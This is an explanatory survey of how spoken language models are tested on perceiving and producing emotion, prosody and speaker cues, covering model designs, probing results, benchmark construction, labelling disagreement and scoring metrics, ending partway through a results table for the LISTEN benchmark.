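# Evaluating how spoken language models perceive and produce emotion, prosody and speaker cues

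## What a voice carries besides words, and how spoken language models process it

A spoken language model is a language model that accepts speech as input. Many also answer in speech, and companies build voice assistants and telephone agents on these speech-to-speech models. Researchers test whether spoken language models understand the words and whether they also pick up how the words are spoken. Suppose a bank's voice agent asks a customer whether she recognises a suspicious payment, and she answers "yes". If she says it promptly and firmly, the agent can let the payment stand. If she says it after a pause, drawn out and fading, a careful agent checks again before doing anything, even though the transcript is the same. The example comes from Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), the launch post for a benchmark by Hume, a company that sells evaluations of voice AI. Hume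 reports that many current voice models miss the difference.

### The cues and the sound behind them

Paralinguistic cues are the information in a voice beyond the words. They fall roughly into four groups. Emotion and attitude cover what speakers feel and the stance they take, such as sarcasm or doubt. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and pausing of speech, including which words a speaker stresses. Non-verbal sounds include laughter, sighs and a listener's "mm-hmm". Speaker traits, such as age, gender and accent, stay with a person from one conversation to the next. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh et al., 2026) adds that a voice can also show signs of health and mental state.

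The groups overlap, since people express much of their emotion through prosody, and a laugh can signal joy or embarrassment. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (De Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025), a taxonomy of speech tests, reserves "paralinguistic" for how someone speaks and classifies the speaker's stable traits as "indexical". The distinction matters because a speaker's mood can change during a call, and a good reply may adapt to the change, whereas it is often unclear whether a stable trait such as accent should affect the reply.

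Four measurable quantities carry most of these cues. Fundamental frequency is the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close. Listeners hear it as pitch, and in adults it usually lies between 80 and 250 cycles per second. A whisper has no fundamental frequency because the vocal folds do not vibrate. Energy is the strength of the sound wave over a short stretch of time, which listeners hear as loudness. Duration is the length of each sound, word and pause, and it sets the pace. Timbre is what distinguishes two voices that hold the same note equally loudly for the same time. It depends on how the energy spreads across high and low frequencies, which is determined by the shape of the throat and mouth and by how tightly the vocal folds close. A breathy voice therefore has a different timbre from a pressed one.

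Every acoustic quantity, such as pitch or energy, carries more than one cue. English speakers usually stress a word by lengthening it, raising its energy and changing its pitch together. Anger and delight both tend to raise pitch and energy. Sad speech and tired speech are both often slow and quiet, and one model that Koduru and colleagues tested described sad recordings as "sleepy".

### Two designs, and the points where tone drops out

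A cascade chains three programs. ChatGPT's original voice feature worked this way, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains. In the example of the hesitant "yes", a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, losing the pause and the fading voice except for anything it keeps as punctuation. A text language model reads "yes" and composes an answer, which a text-to-speech system reads aloud. Only text passes between the programs, so emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on real-time voice interaction, points out.

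A cascade can vary how its speech sounds, because many text-to-speech systems accept a style instruction such as "warm" or "brisk". But it cannot choose a warm voice in response to a customer's worried tone unless its builders run an emotion classifier alongside the speech recogniser and pass the label on as text.

An end-to-end model is designed to work without an intermediate transcript. Its speech encoder converts the waveform into a series of vectors, lists of numbers that each describe a short slice of sound. Some models use these vectors directly. Others round each one to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, producing discrete speech tokens that a language model can handle much like pieces of words. Rounding saves space but can blur subtle differences in tone. According to the 2025 survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, models that take in speech but produce only text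 tend to use continuous vectors, while models that also produce speech tend to use discrete tokens.

Next, an adapter converts the encoder's output into the format of the language model's own word vectors. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes two common types. One is a small neural network that resizes the vectors. The other, the Q-Former, uses a fixed set of learned queries to extract information from the encoder's output. The language model then processes the result together with any text prompt.

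A model that speaks needs two outputs. *What Makes a Good Speech Tokenizer for LLM-Centric Speech Generation?* (2025) calls them a language head, which predicts text, and a speech head, which predicts speech tokens that a decoder turns into audio. Some designs use separate tokens for meaning and acoustic detail, and the tone of the reply depends heavily on the acoustic tokens.

Newer commercial systems mix the two designs. OpenAI's GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time within one model, but hands harder questions to a second, backend model. In the developer version, the backend is a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). This brings back part of the cascade's problem, because a customer's hesitation can affect the backend's reasoning only if the front model puts it into words. The front model can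 still take the hesitation into account when it speaks the answer.

### How much survives inside real models

Direct access to audio does not guarantee that a model uses it. Koduru and colleagues traced speaking style through four open models with recordings from Expresso, a dataset that contains the same sentences in different styles. They used four speakers and seven styles: default, confused, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the style from the model's internal values, and tested it on a speaker left out of its training. Random guessing would be correct 14.3% of the time.

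In the late layers of the audio encoders, the probes reached 82 to 85% for all four models, including Whisper, a recogniser trained only to transcribe words. So even in a cascade, the tone probably reaches the recogniser's internal layers and is lost when the recogniser writes its text.

The other three models connect an encoder to a language model, and their results differed. Style stayed readable at 78 to 80% through the last layer of Qwen2-Audio, which answers in text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which also speaks, it fell to 74%. In Chroma, which converses in a cloned voice, it fell to about 58% at the entry to the main language model, rose again to about 80% and ended near 60%.

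The team then asked each model to describe the speaker's tone in words. Qwen2-Audio named the right style for 19.7% of the recordings, Chroma for 22.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni for 53.7%. For whispered speech, the figures were 1.2%, 14.8% and 93.9%, respectively. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the laughing one. Some of the errors come from the scoring, since the team matched free answers to styles by keyword, and "sleepy" for a sad voice earned no credit. The sample tones in the prompt also left out enunciated speech. These problems cannot explain Qwen2-Audio's 1.2% on whispered speech, because the sample tones included whispering.

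To see what drove the answers, Koduru and colleagues compared how closely the named tone followed the sentence and how closely it followed the style. They used normalised mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, and defined a leakage ratio:

NMI(tone, text) / [NMI(tone, text) + NMI(tone, style)]

A ratio near 1 means the answer depends almost entirely on the words. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.98, Chroma 0.84 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.27. The recordings contain far more sentences than styles, which inflates the ratio, so the team repeated the calculation with the sentences grouped into seven clusters. The ratios fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02, in the same order. Chroma moved from the word-driven side to the voice-driven side, so only the contrast between the two Qwen models looks reliable. Retraining Qwen2-Audio's adapter to favour style over content left its ratio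 at 0.98.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compares the behaviour of end-to-end speech models and cascades. It defines a task's acoustic surplus as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), the information the audio A gives about the correct answer Y minus the information the transcript T gives. Where the surplus is near zero, as in trivia questions, an end-to-end model and a cascade should give the same answers, including the same mistakes. Billa paired each speech model with a cascade built on the same language model, so that differences would come from the handling of audio. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade at a kappa of 0.93 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time.

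Access to audio should help models recognize emotion. On MELD, a set of lines from the television series *Friends*, each labeled with one of seven emotions, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.8%. The three open end-to-end models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%. Part of the cascade's lead over the open models may come from its stronger language model. In Ultravox, however, energy was still easy to recover at the last layer and pitch was partly recoverable, yet removing both from the model's internal values lowered its MELD score by only 3.1 points. Billa advises caution with the erasure results on MELD because removing random directions also disturbed the scores.

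All of these models are older or smaller than the best commercial ones, whose internal layers outside researchers cannot examine. Hume's benchmark covers more than 40 voice models but tests only their behavior. The Hugging Face post reports that some speech-to-speech systems still relied largely on the transcript in 2026. Hume has a commercial interest in showing that voice models need more testing, but this finding fits the laboratory evidence.

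### Understanding a voice and controlling one

Benchmarks test two abilities, and a model can have one without the other. Comprehension means picking up a cue in the user's voice and using it. A test may play a recording and ask what the speaker feels, or present a contrastive pair, in which the same words are spoken in two ways that call for different answers. Controlled production means changing the model's own voice on request, such as speaking more slowly, in a lower voice or more cheerfully, or stressing a particular word.

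A cascade with a good text-to-speech system may do well at production even though the user's tone never reaches its language model. Qwen2-Audio takes in speech but does not produce it. Some systems in Hume's benchmark recognised emotion exceptionally well but struggled to respond naturally. Developers can set GPT-Live-1's tone, pace and style in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, but that feature alone is not evidence that the model notices a caller's mood. A conversation like the one with the bank's customer requires a system to perceive vocal cues and produce them within a second or so.

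### From emotion labels to voice agents

Research on these cues is much older than spoken language models. Early work treated emotion recognition as classification, giving each recording one label from a short list. The speech research conference Interspeech hosted an emotion challenge in 2009 and a Paralinguistic Challenge in 2010, where teams competed to recognise speakers' age, gender and level of interest. Later suites such as SUPERB, which de Seyssel and Dhekane review, attached small trained classifiers to fixed speech encoders and included emotion as one task among many. Once language models could accept audio, benchmarks such as Dynamic-SUPERB and AIR-Bench tested them with questions about recordings and graded their written answers. This format can show whether a model names an emotion correctly, but it doesn't test the model's own voice.

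By December 2026 the most visible ranking of voice models was the Speech to Speech Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Phonic 1.1 led it, according to the firm's current *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI ranked third, after scoring above OpenAI's and Google's models in mid-October (Riley, 2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google...*). Google's Gemini 4 Live, announced on December 2 (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*), ranked just behind it.

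| Model | Index | Speech reasoning | Agent tasks (τ-Voice) | Task success | Listener preference (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 90.1 | 99.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 1051 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 88.9 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 93.8% | 1014 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 94.8% | 1062 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 98.3% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 949 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.3 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 88.3% | 984 |
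| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 62.8 | 71.3% | 26.2% | 74.1% | 1078 |

The index averages four components with equal weight, and Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* shows that none of them tests paralinguistic cues directly. Speech reasoning consists of 1,000 logic, navigation and counting questions in synthetic voices. A judge model receives the question, the official answer and the model's answer, and marks the model's answer right or wrong. In τ-Voice, a simulated customer calls about a flight, a purchase or a phone contract, and the agent passes mainly if the database ends in the correct state. An earlier version of the test included a tense, impatient caller, but an agent could ignore her temper without losing points if it solved her problem. Task success depends on whether the agent made the right final tool call, such as booking the appointment the caller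 requested.

The preference score comes closest to testing the voice. Paid participants each hold a live conversation with two models, whose identities are hidden, and choose the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis turns these votes into an Elo rating, a scale on which a larger gap means a more predictable winner, and converts the rating to points as 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo)/400)). A rating of 1,000 gives 76 points. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports that, in the conversations reviewed at launch, preferred models seemed to answer quickly, sound natural and produce few audio faults. A flat or ill-judged tone may lose a model votes, but one overall vote cannot separate the effect of tone from that of a slow reply. The published examples are errands such as ordering pizza or asking about pool hours, where the caller's mood hardly matters. At launch, a cascade from ElevenLabs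 ranked fifth in preference and third in task success.

The index used to include a component somewhat closer to prosody. It measured whether a model waits through a natural pause, takes its turn at the right moment and keeps talking when the listener only murmurs "mm-hmm". De Seyssel and Dhekane count these behaviours as paralinguistic. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced this component of the average with task success, and now reports the older scores separately.

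## How test recordings are made and labelled

A test of how well a model hears emotion, prosody and speaker cues needs recordings in which the correct answer depends on the voice. The task scores in the Artificial Analysis index don't need such recordings. The test also needs labels that match what people hear, and listeners often disagree.

### The same words, spoken twice

The bank customer's "yes", spoken once promptly and once with hesitation, makes a simple contrastive pair. A system given only the transcript receives "yes" both times. If it always lets the payment stand, or always checks, it gets one of the two recordings right. If it lets the payment stand with probability p, it is right with probability p on the prompt recording and 1 − p on the hesitant one, which averages one half. A better language model does not help, because the difference between the recordings is not in the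 text. Accuracy reliably above 50% requires information from the audio.

The argument holds when the tester scores both versions and allows only two answers. In free conversation, a transcript-only system can score below half if its reply suits neither version, or above half if a lenient grader accepts the same vague reply for both. A stricter score credits a pair only when the model gets both versions right. A system that always gives the same answer then scores zero, and one that guesses scores at most 25% on average, the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it picks a given answer.

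Recordings compared for style or emotion should share a speaker as well as a sentence. Koduru and colleagues built each Expresso pair from one sentence read by one speaker, so that only the style changed. If one actor recorded all the happy clips and another all the sad ones, a model could tell them apart by recognising the actor.

Using the same words in both recordings of a pair isolates the cue being tested, but does not always make the test easier. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models compare two recordings, includes pairs with the same words and pairs with different words. On speaking style, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 83.8% when the words matched, and all models did much worse when the words differed. On emphasis, Gemini scored higher with different words (56.4%) than with matching words (43.5%), probably because two different sentences also differ in rhythm and intonation,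 which makes a stressed word easier to notice. Two readings of one sentence may differ only in the pitch, energy and length of a single word. Human listeners did about equally well in both conditions.

Wording matters even when a test pairs two recordings of the same sentence in different styles. A system that uses only the transcript gets the surprised version of "Wow, that's surprising" right, and the sad version sounds odd to anyone. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) kept only sentences that a language model judged equally likely in either style, such as "I just got a call from my boss". Neutral wording matters even more in tests without pairs, where it is the main protection against the lexical shortcut, which is inferring the emotion from the words.

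To test how a model responds, the cue must also affect what counts as a good reply. In RAVDESS, a widely used set of acted recordings, 24 actors speak only two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door". The makers chose them because both have seven syllables and their words are similarly common and familiar, according to *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*. Each actor speaks them in eight emotions, and no emotion accounts for more than 8 of an actor's 60 spoken clips. A transcript-only system that always names the same emotion therefore scores at most about 13%, which makes RAVDESS a good test of emotion recognition. But neither sentence calls for a particular reply, whatever the emotion, so the recordings cannot show whether a model responds well.

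### Measuring what the words give away

When a test has no pairs or asks open questions, testers can't calculate the transcript-only score in advance and have to measure it. *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (Wang, Sailor and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,567 questions about speech clips of 30 to 60 seconds. A language model graded the answers, and the team converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. On questions meant to require both the content and the voice, such as why a speaker was happy, the better of two cascades scored 56.2. Qwen2-Audio, which takes the recording as input, scored 50.9, even though the team ran it on both the first and last 30 seconds of each clip and kept the better answer. GPT-4o scored highest, at 67.5. Without the cascade's score, a reader might attribute nearly all of GPT-4o's result to its use of the audio.

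Even on direct questions about emotion, gender and the number of speakers, the cascade scored 44.2, against 62.3 for Qwen2-Audio. The words spoken often hint at the answers.

On clips of 10 to 30 seconds, the same cascade scored 64.4 on the combined questions and Qwen2-Audio scored 48.7. That gap is less trustworthy because the score weights each question type equally. The 13 questions about who said what counted as much as the 302 about emotion, and the cascade did unusually well on those 13.

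The baseline also depends on its language model. The team's other cascade used the same speech recogniser with a different language model and scored 51.5 on the long clips, almost five points lower. Comparison with a weak text model makes any speech model appear to use the audio well. Billa's matched cascades avoid this problem. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tests models on the transcript alone, the audio alone and both together. The combined condition matters because a model may recognise a tone from the audio alone but still base its answer on the words when it also has the transcript.

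### Where the speech comes from

Test recordings can come from actors, television, podcasts or software. The hours and speaker counts below for CREMA-D, IEMOCAP and MELD are from *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Size | Speakers | Label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 1,440 spoken audio clips | 24 actors | Requested emotion, plus 10 listener ratings per clip | Two sentences, clearest takes only |
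| CREMA-D | 7,442 clips, 5 h 16 min | 91 actors | Requested emotion, plus separate ratings of voice, face and both | Voice alone often conveys a different emotion |
| IEMOCAP | 12 h 26 min | 10 actors | Listeners' choice | Few speakers, few raters per clip |
| ESD | About 29 h | 10 English, 10 Mandarin | Requested emotion | Read sentences, five emotions |
| MELD | 30 h 45 min | 407 | One of seven emotions, chosen by annotators | Dramatic acting, revealing dialogue |
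| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | 409 h, 267,905 clips | 3,641 identified | At least five listener ratings per clip | Emotion models helped to choose most clips |
| Text-to-speech | As much as needed | As many voices as the software offers | Requested style | The voice may not carry the style |

Acted corpora contain the same sentences spoken in different emotions, which makes the emotions easy to compare. CREMA-D's actors spoke 12 sentences in six emotions, and ESD's speakers read 350 sentences in five. But actors who know the target emotion tend to exaggerate it. RAVDESS added to this effect because its makers recorded several takes of each line and kept the two that conveyed the emotion most clearly in face and voice. A model that handles such clips well may still miss mild irritation in a phone call.

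IEMOCAP, in which pairs of actors perform dialogues, sounds more like conversation, as does MELD. But scriptwriters make sure that an audience can follow the characters' emotions, partly through the words. This may help explain why Billa's cascade did so well on MELD.

MSP-Podcast comes closest to ordinary speech. Its makers cut 6,007 freely licensed podcasts into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, long enough for a listener to judge and short enough that the emotion rarely changes midway. Listeners chose one main emotion from eight, or "other", and rated how positive, how active and how dominant the speaker sounded, each from 1 to 7. Fear is the main emotion in only 1,943 clips. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) counts 30,647 clips in the first two test sets of release 1.11, but the same sets hold 61,116 clips in release 2.0, so a score is hard to interpret without its release number. The makers keep the third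 test set's labels private and score submissions through a website, so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

Natural recordings rarely contain the same sentence spoken in two ways, such as once happily and once sadly. Yang and colleagues found 709 usable clips of real speech in IEMOCAP and 781 in MELD, none with such a counterpart. They also found too few real clips in which the speaker's age or gender should change the reply. A request to read a book aloud, for example, gets the same answer whoever makes it.

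Text-to-speech systems let a tester request any sentence in any style. Yang and colleagues used them to produce 1,200 pairs, less than three and a half hours of audio. However, the label is only the instruction given to the software, which may not follow it or may add something the tester didn't request. For the items on age, the team cloned voices from a corpus of children who speak English as a foreign language. Accent may therefore reveal age, so a model could pass without detecting that the voice is a child's.

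### What the filters remove

Test makers usually put synthetic speech through up to three checks, and Yang and colleagues used all of them. The first concerns the words. A speech recogniser transcribes the clip, and the tester calculates its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the script

If a speech recogniser gets one word wrong and misses another in a ten-word sentence, the word error rate is 20%. Discarding clips above a chosen limit filters out garbled audio, but recognisers also perform poorly on sobbing, laughing and whispering, so a strict limit can remove the most expressive deliveries.

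Next, an emotion classifier such as emotion2vec scores how well each clip matches the requested emotion, and the tester discards clips with low scores. This filtering favours speech models that agree with the classifier. Suppose a text-to-speech system makes 100 sad clips and the classifier recognises 60 of them as sad. A speech model that makes exactly the same decisions as the classifier would score 60% on the full set and 100% on the clips that remain. Some of the 40 discarded clips are failures of synthesis, but others may express a subtle sadness that a person would hear at once, and a better model could have shown its advantage on those. The test is even more circular if the same classifier also helps to grade the replies, as a retrained version of emotion2vec does in *ParaS2S*.

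In the last check, listeners remove clips whose words or style are wrong, but they cannot restore clips that the classifier has already discarded. Wang and colleagues instead had emotion2vec propose a label for each clip, which three annotators corrected where necessary. This keeps the difficult clips, but annotators may accept a plausible suggestion too easily.

The MSP-Podcast team had millions of usable speaking turns, most of them probably neutral, and could not pay people to label them all. They therefore ranked the turns by the predictions of many emotion models, using more than 48 criteria, and sent the promising ones to listeners. Some of the models scored only the sentiment of the transcript, which probably raised the share of clips whose words already express the emotion. After colleagues warned about bias, Busso's team built a second test set from 117 podcasts without selecting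 turns this way.

| | Test 1 (models helped to select) | Test 2 (no emotion selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral clips | 27% | 46% |
| Listener agreement on emotion (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Baseline model's score (macro-F1) | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The baseline is WavLM, a speech encoder that the team trained further on the corpus. Macro-F1 averages its performance over the eight emotions with equal weight. The unselected speech was harder for both people and software. The comparison overstates the effect of selection, because test 2 also contains very few examples of some emotions, such as 116 fearful clips. Still, a benchmark built from clips picked by a classifier will probably make the models it tests look better than they are.

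Removing clips on which listeners disagree has a similar effect. In MSP-Podcast 2.0, 18% of clips have no winning emotion. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) notes that an Interspeech 2025 challenge left such clips out of its test set.

### Intended and perceived emotion

The label on an acted clip may record the emotion the actor tried to express or the one listeners heard, and the two can differ considerably. Singh, Cao and Liu (2025), in *CHUCKLE*, compared them in CREMA-D. When listeners heard only the voice, their label matched the actor's target for 41.6% of clips. The figure was 95.7% for neutral clips, 60.6% for anger, 26.0% for happiness and 16.4% for sadness. For 3,699 of the 7,442 clips, a clear majority agreed on an emotion the actor had not intended.

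Viewers who watched the clips without sound chose the emotion the actor intended for 95.6% of happy clips, presumably because they saw a smile. A speech test that uses labels from people who both saw and heard the clips therefore marks a model wrong for missing cues that are not in the audio. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that many earlier speech studies used these audio-visual labels or did not specify which labels they used.

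*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) uses Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus of 6,902 acted clips in seven emotions, each with five listener votes. Individual listeners picked the intended emotion 66.4% of the time. The most common of the five votes matched it more often, for 79.1% of clips, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Listeners most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness.

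The choice of label changes a model's score even when the audio is the same. In one study, the best of the small classifiers trained on three speech encoders reached 82.5% when the target was the intended emotion and 74.6% when it was the listeners' top choice, averaged over the seven emotions. These scores measure agreement with different labels, so the higher one is not evidence of a better model. The listeners' choice is usually more relevant for a voice agent, since people judge its reply by how the caller sounded. The intended emotion is more useful for checking whether an actor or a text-to-speech system did what the tester asked.

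### Majority vote or the full spread

Most benchmarks turn several votes into one label. This loses nothing when the vote is unanimous, and the classifier trained on listeners' top choices was right on 92.3% of those clips. It was right on 44.0% of clips where only two of the five listeners chose the winning label, and on 48.4% of ties. Giordano and colleagues broke ties by the order of emotions in their list, so a model could name an emotion with as many votes as the winner and still be marked wrong.

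A label can record the spread of listeners' votes instead of only the majority choice. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the label becomes 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise, and the tester compares the model's probabilities with it. One measure is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences, where lower is better. A model that is certain of joy scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. A model that gives joy 0.45 and surprise 0.55 scores 0.045. Under majority voting, the first model would be right and the second wrong, although the second model's probabilities are much closer to the listeners' votes.

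When Giordano and colleagues trained classifiers on the full spread of listeners' votes, the classifiers' top choices barely improved, but their probabilities followed the votes more closely, especially on ambiguous clips. An agent that detects ambiguity in a voice can ask a question before it offers sympathy or congratulations. But five votes give only a rough estimate of how a wider public would divide, and IEMOCAP has fewer, with an average of 2.13 annotators per clip according to *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024).

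### Kappa

Raw agreement between two listeners is misleading because some of it is luck. Kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 clips as angry, happy, sad or neutral, each using the four labels equally often, and they agree on 70. The chance that both pick "angry" at random is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the same holds for the other three labels, so chance agreement is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved, which here is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

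Kappa depends on how common each label is. If both people call 70 of the 100 clips neutral and use each of the three other labels for 10, chance agreement rises to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The same 70 matches then give a kappa of only 0.375. This is one reason kappa fell in MSP-Podcast's second test set, where neutral speech dominates.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job and also works for numerical ratings.

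| Recordings | Agreement on emotion |
|---|---|
| RAVDESS, voice only, normal intensity | 0.41 |
| RAVDESS, voice only, strong intensity | 0.52 |
| RAVDESS, face and voice, strong intensity | 0.71 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.48 |
| Emozionalmente (alpha) | 0.48 |
| MSP-Podcast, earlier release | 0.23 |
| MSP-Podcast 2.0, whole corpus | 0.41 |
| MSP-Podcast 2.0, test 3 (equal numbers of each emotion) | 0.51 |

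The IEMOCAP figure and the earlier one for MSP-Podcast come from *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022). The scale used in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* counts values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Agreement on voice-only labels is moderate even when trained actors are recorded in a studio.

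MSP-Podcast's improvement followed a change in who labelled its clips. In 2021 its makers noticed signs of bots among their online workers, including whole batches of clips labelled "happy", so they discarded the work of 430 people and moved the task to trained students. Each student received a weekly report on how well their labels agreed with the others'. Students with low agreement had to re-label disputed clips and then see what their colleagues had chosen. This surely removed careless answers, but it may also have taught the students to judge emotion the same way. If so, part of the improvement reflects a shared convention that ordinary callers do not know.

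### The ceiling that noisy ratings set

Disagreement also limits the score of a perfect system. The effect is easiest to see with numerical ratings, such as how positive a voice sounds from 1 to 7. Treat each person's rating as the true value T plus an independent error E, with errors of the same size for everyone. The correlation between two raters is then the share of the variation that comes from the true value:

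r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A perfect judge reports T itself. Its correlation with one rater is the square root of r, because only the rater's score contains error. If two single raters correlate at 0.6, the perfect judge correlates with either of them at √0.6, or about 0.77. A system can therefore agree with a person better than another person does without detecting anything that people miss.

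Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. For the average of k raters it is

√( k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r) )

With r at 0.6, this gives 0.94 for five raters and 0.97 for ten. A correlation of 0.75 is therefore close to the maximum against one rater but leaves clear room for improvement against ten.

On MSP-Podcast, the WavLM baseline scored 0.72 for valence (how positive a voice sounds) on test 1 and 0.55 on test 2, a drop of 24%. Listener agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.57 on test 1 and 0.23 on test 2. If those values are used for r and each clip had five raters, the ceilings are about 0.93 and 0.77. The model reached 77% of the first ceiling and 71% of the second, so most of the drop comes from noisier labels. This calculation is rough because some clips have more raters and alpha is not exactly a correlation.

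The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors, which is doubtful for speech. If cheerful words influence how two listeners rate a flat voice, their errors are correlated, r comes out too high, and the calculated ceiling no longer applies. A system that relies on the words in the same way can then match the ratings more closely than one that rates the voice correctly.

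## Recognising emotion when the words do not show it

A tester who has recordings and labels must still choose what to ask the model and how to score its answers. Both choices affect how well a model can do from the words alone.

### What the tests ask

The simplest format is forced choice. The tester plays a clip, lists several emotions and asks which one the speaker expresses. A program can score the answers, and random guessing among k options is right 1/k of the time.

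In question answering, the model replies in its own words. Some questions ask only what the speaker feels, while others, such as why the speaker is frustrated, also require understanding what was said. A second language model usually grades the replies, so its errors affect the score. A question can also give away the emotion, as in "Why does the speaker sound frustrated?"

Dialogue tests ask the model to infer something no single sentence states. *HumDial-EIBench* (2026) uses scripted conversations that 52 speakers acted out with natural pauses, sighs and hesitations. One task asks how the speaker's emotion changed over the conversation, and its wrong options reverse the emotion or scramble the order of events. Another asks what caused the emotion, and its wrong options are facts the speaker mentioned that did not cause it. One wrong option fits the words but not the voice, so a model that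 picks it has probably relied on the text. The questions are multiple choice, so no grader is needed.

Some benchmarks arrange their tasks in steps. *EchoMind* (2025) tests a model on the spoken content, then on the vocal cues, and then on reasoning that needs both, which helps show where a model fails. *MULTI-Bench* (2025) has about 3,200 samples in five tasks, from emotion recognition to emotional support in conversation. The six models it tested did well on basic understanding and worse on reasoning over several turns.

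### Accuracy, average recall and chance

Accuracy is the share of clips that a model labels correctly. It is misleading when one emotion dominates, as neutral speech does in most natural recordings. In a test with 70 neutral clips and 10 each of angry, happy and sad speech, a model that labels every clip neutral would reach 70% accuracy while mislabelling every angry, happy and sad clip.

| Model | Neutral correct (of 70) | Angry (of 10) | Happy (of 10) | Sad (of 10) | Accuracy | Average recall |
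|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "neutral" | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 25% |
| Uses the voice, with errors | 40 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 61% | 67% |

The model that ignores the audio has the higher accuracy. Recall is the share of one emotion's clips that a model gets right, and average recall gives every emotion the same weight. The model that ignores the audio has recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, which average 25%.

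With k emotions, chance average recall is always 1/k. A model that ignores the audio and answers emotion i with probability pᵢ gets, on average, a share pᵢ of that emotion's clips right, and the mean of these probabilities is 1/k because they sum to 1. Chance accuracy depends on both the answer probabilities and the mix of clips. It is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ, where qᵢ is emotion i's share of the test. On these 100 clips, a model that ignores the audio and answers "neutral" half the time and each other emotion a sixth of the time would have a chance accuracy of 0.5 × 0.7 + 3 × (1/6 × 0.1) = 0.40.

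### LISTEN

LISTEN, the benchmark in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, has 7,939 forced-choice questions on clips that average 3.5 seconds, with 5 to 10 emotions to choose from. The questions differ in what the words reveal about the emotion.

In the neutral-words condition (3,428 questions), actors speak sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions. The clips come from acted corpora, including CREMA-D, RAVDESS and ESD. In the matching condition (3,155 questions), words and voice express the same emotion, in clips from IEMOCAP, MELD, MSP-Podcast and similar sets. The conflicting condition (381 questions) uses sarcastic lines from television shows. The last condition (975 questions) uses only nonverbal sounds such as laughs, sighs and breaths.

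The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five models on the clips: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and the open models Qwen2.5-Omni (7 billion parameters), Qwen3-Omni (30 billion) and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. "Most common" is the score for always naming the most frequent emotion.

| Condition and input | Random pick | Most common | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Baichuan-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
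|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, audio | 12.5 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 34.9 |
| Neutral words, audio + transcript | 12.5 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 25.3 | 15.2 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Matching, transcript only | 6.7 | 26.5 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| Matching, audio | 6.7 | 26.5 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 36.0 | 30.7 | 37.6 |
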